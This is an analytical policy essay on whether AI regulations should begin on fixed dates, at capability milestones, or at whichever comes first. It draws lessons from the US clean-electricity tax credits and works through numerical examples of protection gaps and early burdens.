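American tax credits for renewable energy used to run until a fixed date. Congress created the main one for wind power in 1992 and extended it many times, sometimes after letting it expire. Wind farms took years to plan, so developers had to guess whether a project would still qualify when they began building it.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wanted to end this. In a statement about his reform bill, Wyden (2021) complained that some technologies had large, permanent tax breaks while others had "short-term, temporary extensions". His bill would end the credits when the country met its emissions goals instead of on particular dates, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *The CEAA Proposes Alternative Structuring of Energy Tax Credits*.

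Congress adopted a version of this idea in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which created new credits for power plants that emit no greenhouse gases. The text of the Internal Revenue Code's *Clean electricity production credit* from that year ties the phase-out to an "applicable year". This was the later of 2032 and the year in which the government found that emissions from electricity had fallen to 25% of their 2022 level. The credit would then shrink in steps, depending on when construction of a plant began:

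| Share of the credit | Target met by 2032 | Target met in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2033 or earlier | 2041 or earlier |
| 75% | 2034 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2043 |
| None | 2036 onwards | 2044 onwards |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *These Are the Critical Issues to Track* explains that legislators wanted to stop the credits from repeatedly lapsing and restarting, while signalling that they would eventually end. The date guaranteed investors about a decade of support, and the emissions target would extend that support if the country's emissions were still well above it.

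The uncertainty in this rule favoured developers, because they knew the earliest date the credit could end and it could only last longer than that. Under the EU's proposed readiness test for high-risk AI, companies knew the latest date the rules could start, but the rules could also start sooner. That may be why a condition appealed to one industry and worried much of another. Businesses can plan around an uncertain date quite easily if they know the worst case and it is far enough away.

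Nobody knew when the target would be met. The research firm Rhodium Group did not expect it to be met before 2036, though it noted that new rules for power plants could change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Credits for "Clean Electricity"* describes a government laboratory's main scenario, in which the target is met in the mid-2030s.

That scenario also showed a flaw in the condition. Once the credits ended, emissions would rise again from the late 2030s until 2050. The credits had helped keep emissions low, so meeting the target didn't show that emissions would stay low without them. A law could avoid this by requiring emissions to stay low for several years while the credits shrank, or by bringing the credits back if emissions rose.

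AI policies could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a law required outside testing of AI models until there had been no serious incident for three years. Three such years might mean that the models had become safe, or that the testing was catching the dangerous ones. Ending the testing would be reckless in the second case. A condition for lifting a safeguard should therefore measure whether the danger would remain without it, which is harder than counting incidents.

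The emissions condition lasted less than three years before Congress removed it from the tax code in July 2025 (legislative notes reprinted by CustomsMobile). The Congressional Research Service's *The Production Tax Credit* (2026) gives the new dates. Wind and solar plants qualify only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or if they start producing electricity by the end of 2027. Other clean technologies, such as nuclear and geothermal power, get the full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033. For later starts, the credit falls to 75%, then 50%, then zero.

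The dates for the other technologies are those in the middle column of the table above. Congress took the earliest phase-out that the 2022 law allowed for them and made it fixed. EU legislators similarly took the latest start dates in the Commission's proposal and made them fixed. In both cases the text already contained a date, so removing the condition took little new drafting.

The expected savings from changing the two new clean electricity credits came from the early cut-off for wind and solar and from new restrictions on foreign involvement. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates costs for Congress, put the savings at $152 billion between 2026 and 2033, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Dropping the emissions target could not have saved any of that, because the full credit would have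 been available until the end of 2033 whether or not the country met the target, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the condition failed because it was a condition.

The main reason was political. In an executive order signed three days after the law, President Trump called wind and solar power expensive and unreliable, and said that subsidising them made the country dependent on foreign adversaries. A government with these views would presumably also have cut short a credit with a fixed end date of 2032. Supporters of the condition had hoped it would spare the credits repeated fights in Congress, but a new majority can repeal a condition as easily as a date.

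The new dates gave developers a strong reason to do just enough work before July 2026 to count as having begun construction. The executive order directed the Treasury to prevent this "artificial acceleration" and to restrict lenient tests unless a substantial part of the plant had been built. A deadline that exempted existing AI models would similarly tempt companies to release models early to avoid the new rules. A capability threshold sets no date to beat, although a company might keep a model just below the threshold or avoid testing it.

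Emissions are a better basis for a condition than most measures of AI, because their definition doesn't need to change every few months and no single company can change the national total much. In AI, a few companies decide what to build, run many of the tests and know the results first. But having a well-measured condition did not protect the credits, and Congress dropped the 25% target when it was still years away. An AI law whose trigger is several years away would have to survive at least one change of government before it had any effect.

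## How can a policy combine a milestone with a date?

The simplest combination is a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a milestone or on a backstop date, whichever comes first. The milestone can bring the rule forward if AI develops quickly, and the date ensures that the rule still takes effect if nobody recognises that AI has reached the milestone. How well this works depends largely on how long the rule takes to set up.

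### The timing problem

A trigger protects people only if the gap between the milestone and the harm is at least as long as the lead time. Write G for that gap, L for the lead time, and R for the time officials need to recognise that AI has reached the milestone. The rule arrives in time if

R + L ≤ G

Faster AI progress shortens the gap between a milestone and a dangerous capability (G), but it has little effect on the lead time a rule needs (L), since parliaments and courts don't speed up with it. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have lately been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a milestone that would once have come 18 months before a dangerous capability would come only about nine and a half months before it. A rule with a 12-month lead time would then take effect two and a half months after the capability arrived, instead of six months before.

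Most of the experts polled for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, expected that over the next decade AI would outpace governments' ability to regulate it. One noted that the EU's AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed.

Governments can lengthen the gap by slowing AI down, or shorten the lead time by preparing in advance. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Preparation is usually cheaper, and a government can do much of it without persuading its rivals to do the same.

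It also seems badly needed. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model that is already in use. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government couldn't do it in time without specific preparation. Readiness looked worse for a loss of control over AI than for biological or cyber attacks, where existing institutions could handle part of the response. The study was a small pilot and the team did the rating itself, so the general finding is more credible than the details.

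### Three designs compared

An invented example shows what each design gains and loses. Legislators are considering a rule with a 12-month lead time. They don't know when a dangerous capability will arrive, but they expect a warning milestone to come first:

| Capability arrives | Chance | Warning milestone | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2028 | 30% | October 2027 | 9 |
| July 2030 | 40% | January 2029 | 18 |
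| July 2034 | 30% | July 2031 | 36 |

There is also a 25% chance, whichever date turns out to be right, that nobody recognises the milestone until the capability itself arrives.

With a fixed start in January 2029, people go unprotected for six months if the capability arrives in July 2028, and otherwise not at all. The expected time without protection is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 months.

With the trigger alone, the rule takes effect 12 months after a recognised milestone. That is three months too late in the earliest case and soon enough in the other two. If nobody recognises the milestone, the rule takes effect 12 months late in every case. The expected time without protection is 0.75 × 0.3 × 3 + 0.25 × 12, or about 3.7 months.

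If the rule starts at the milestone or in January 2029, whichever comes first, there is no gap in the two later cases. In the earliest case, the gap is three months if officials recognise the milestone and six if they don't. The expected gap is therefore 0.3 × (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6), or about 1.1 months.

Starting too early has a cost as well, because companies then bear the rule before there is any danger for it to prevent. The last row of this table adds a later backstop for comparison:

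| Design | Expected months without protection | Expected months of early burden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start in January 2029 | 1.8 | 27.0 |
| Trigger alone | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Trigger or January 2029 | 1.1 | 27.0 |
| Trigger or January 2031 | 2.2 | 14.4 |

Adding the trigger to the January 2029 date reduces the time without protection and adds no early burden. The trigger changes the start date only if the capability arrives in 2028, and in that case the rule still starts after the capability arrives. So the fixed date alone is never the best choice in this example.

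The trigger alone has by far the lowest early burden, but the best design depends on how much worse a month without protection is than a month of early burden. If it is less than about five times as bad, the trigger alone is best. Between five and twelve times, the 2031 backstop is best, and above twelve, the 2029 backstop is best.

Many people would put the ratio far above twelve for help with making a biological weapon. But Sarma and colleagues warn that the harms of acting early are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear. Rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source work and hinder AI tools for defence. They add that anyone who points only to the risk of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution.

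The ranking depends most on the 25% chance that officials miss the milestone. If they were certain to recognise it, the trigger alone would leave 0.9 months without protection, the same as either combination, and would impose less early burden. The trigger protects better than the fixed 2029 date only if the chance of missing the milestone is below about 8%.

The trigger also helps only if the warning is long enough. If every warning were half as long, the trigger would never start the rule before the January 2029 backstop. Even in the earliest case, it would start the rule seven and a half months after the capability arrived, and the backstop would already have taken effect by then. If faster AI progress shortens the warnings, a combined rule can therefore become an ordinary deadline.

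### Choosing the warning sign

In the example, choosing a milestone that comes six months earlier would cut the trigger's expected time without protection only slightly, from 3.7 months to 3.0, because most of that time comes from failing to recognise the milestone at all. It would also raise the early burden from 7.2 months to 11.

An earlier milestone is more useful if the harm can't be undone. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that once a company has trained a dangerous model, nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on just a few, so its use is much harder to control than its training. A rule meant to prevent such models has to be in force before training starts, so a test of the finished model comes too late to trigger it.

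Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks that nobody knows where the points of no return are. A government might recognise one only after passing it, so Barnett would rather act early than wait for clearer signals. The recommended first steps include tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor how the chips are used. Barnett describes the burden of these steps as relatively small. That is fair compared with halting AI development, but the recommendations also include limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would be a real burden on those buyers.

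Combining preparations like these with a trigger can improve on every design in the table. Suppose nine of the rule's twelve months of lead time go on drafting, hiring and testing equipment. If the government does this work by a fixed date in early 2027, the trigger then needs only three months to take effect. The expected time without protection falls to about 0.8 months and the early burden is about 13 months, so the trigger alone does better than both combinations on both measures. The government still has to pay for the preparation, some of which may go to waste, but it makes sense to set a date for the slow, cheap steps and save the trigger for the burdensome restrictions.

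A second indicator can reduce the chance of missing the milestone. If officials have an independent 25% chance of missing each of two indicators, they miss both about 6% of the time. If either indicator can start the rule, the trigger alone would leave 1.6 months without protection, less than the fixed 2029 date would. If the rule needs both indicators, the chance of a miss rises to 44% and the time without protection to 5.8 months.

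Indicators in AI are rarely independent, however. Two tests of the same ability may become too easy together, or miss the same danger. Letting either indicator trigger the rule also produces more false alarms, which the example leaves out. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other, the chance of at least one is 19%.

It helps to choose indicators that would fail for different reasons, such as a laboratory test, a measure of how much AI speeds up research, and reports of real incidents. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of the risk of preparing for only one scenario. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

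### Who decides, and who has to prove it?

Even with a good indicator, someone must have the authority to declare that AI has reached the milestone. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. They want governments to decide well in advance who will act, and with what powers and resources.

In his latest essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and nobody outside Anthropic has a part in the decision.

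Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows an approach from banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have been able to make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. They consult a published indicator, the gap between the ratio of lending to national income and its usual trend. They must respond to the indicator publicly but need not follow it, an arrangement called "guided discretion". Mehta proposes a similar index of how fast the most advanced AI is improving, with a government coordinator who must respond to it. If a model crossed a declared danger threshold, controls would tighten at once, even if the index had not yet risen.

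An average over several months is hard for a company to manipulate with one well-timed result. It reacts slowly to a sudden jump, but the threshold would catch that. The comparison with banking is limited. Banking regulators have decades of data on lending and can compel banks to report, whereas Mehta's formulas contain placeholder numbers and neither of the American agencies suggested for the job can currently require AI companies to report incidents.

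Legislators also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The rule could take effect once a regulator shows that AI has reached the milestone, or it could take effect unless the company shows that AI hasn't. This matters when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2025, for example, Anthropic turned on stronger protections without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold.

Putting the burden of proof on companies produces fewer missed milestones but more false alarms. That tradeoff seems reasonable for measures that are easy to reverse, such as extra monitoring. It is harder to defend for a long halt in development, which might never end because a company can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

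### Should a trigger start a rule or a review?

In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic responses and instead recommend "clear reassessment triggers". Governments would write contingency plans for the early arrival of advanced AI and decide in advance which concrete, observable developments should make them reconsider those plans. One example is an AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. They think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, so they recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

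A review guards against a badly chosen milestone, but it takes time. If it adds three months to the lead time in the example, the trigger's expected time without protection rises from 3.7 months to 5.1. Central banks could accept that kind of delay with their unemployment thresholds, but a government facing an irreversible danger may not be able to. The government could let the milestone start the rule provisionally, then hold the review to decide whether to keep the rule. A mistaken trigger would then lead to a few months of unnecessary regulation.

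The RAND study states that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This matters little for the advice on triggers, because readers can assess that argument for themselves, but the study's factual claims deserve more checking. For example, it repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' AI predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, although in 2016 Grace traced that finding to a spreadsheet error. The researchers' checks didn't catch this mistake, which is of a kind that human authors also make.

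Reviewing rules on a fixed schedule is also useful. Mehta would revise the reporting rules at least once a year and allow emergency changes when a new kind of risk appears. Reviews also matter because a rule's protection may wear off. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), restricting what AI can do becomes less feasible and less effective over time, so societies also need to plan how they will live with the capability. The worked example counts people as protected from the day the rule starts, which is too optimistic if the protection doesn't last. Regulators could use each scheduled review to assess how much longer the restriction will work and whether other defences will be ready before it stops working.

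### A milestone that starts a clock

A policy can also use a milestone to start a timed wait. Amodei's proposed speed limit, for example, would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. This avoids having to predict when the model will be ready, and anyone can check when the wait is over. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days, though *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could grow over time.

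The delay to superintelligence may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because a company can keep doing research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Simply counting how many generations of AI models fit into a year leaves this out, and so overstates the delay.

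A four-month delay to the capability could still be useful. In the worked example, if the capability arrives in July 2028 and officials recognise the milestone, the trigger is three months late. Four months would close that gap, but 37 days would not. The four-month delay would not help a government that hadn't started preparing.

Critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Even over six more generations of models, which he considers an optimistic number, the waits would total only twelve weeks. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, so judging them as a complete plan is a little unfair. But he proposes the 60-day wait as law, and on Gould and Bostock's figures it would fall far short of the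 extra year or two that he has said would greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. In this plan, only the end of the pause depends on a condition. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

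### How much does the forecast matter?

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that nobody should plan around a single date, because informed people disagree too much for a narrow forecast to be reasonable and many of them are very unsure. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

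Ord describes two mistakes policymakers make when they hear about this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until there is only time for a rushed response.

The worked example supports him. In it, the dangerous capability is most likely to arrive in July 2030, and a planner who treated that date as the forecast might start the rule then. The expected result would be 7.2 months without protection and 14.4 months of early burden. A trigger with a January 2031 backstop would have the same expected early burden but less than a third of the expected time without protection.

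Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI that comes early, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the possibility that it comes later. Some useful work takes years to have an effect. He gives the example of a book that needs five years, which keeps about 80% of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first. He also points out that different companies and technology may lead the field by 2035, so a rule written closely around today's companies and technology may not fit.

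In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the range is wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on the early dates, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. He also expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI comes later than work aimed at later dates would be if AI comes early. This seems right for much of the preparation governments need, since a team that can evaluate AI models in 2027 will still be useful in 2034. It is less true of restrictions, because their burden grows the longer they are in force before the danger arrives.

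Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that refining the forecasts helps much. She thinks it has been clear for years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, so people should be working on solutions. In her view, a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people drop promising projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. She proposes an indefinite pause on the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed, a policy that doesn't depend on exactly how far AI has come.

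Small changes in a forecast often don't change which kind of policy is best. Suppose the chances of the three arrival dates in the example move from 30%, 40% and 30% to 50%, 30% and 20%. Combining the trigger with a January 2029 backstop still gives the best protection, and the trigger alone still has the lowest early burden.

The best backstop date can depend on the forecast, though. For someone who thinks a month without protection is ten times as bad as a month of early burden, the better backstop is January 2031 under the first forecast and January 2029 under the second. The case for a pause also depends more on forecasts than Elmore suggests. A pause might work equally well whenever the danger comes, but people who expect the danger in 2050 would have to accept decades of delay, and they have good reason to ask how likely the earlier dates are.
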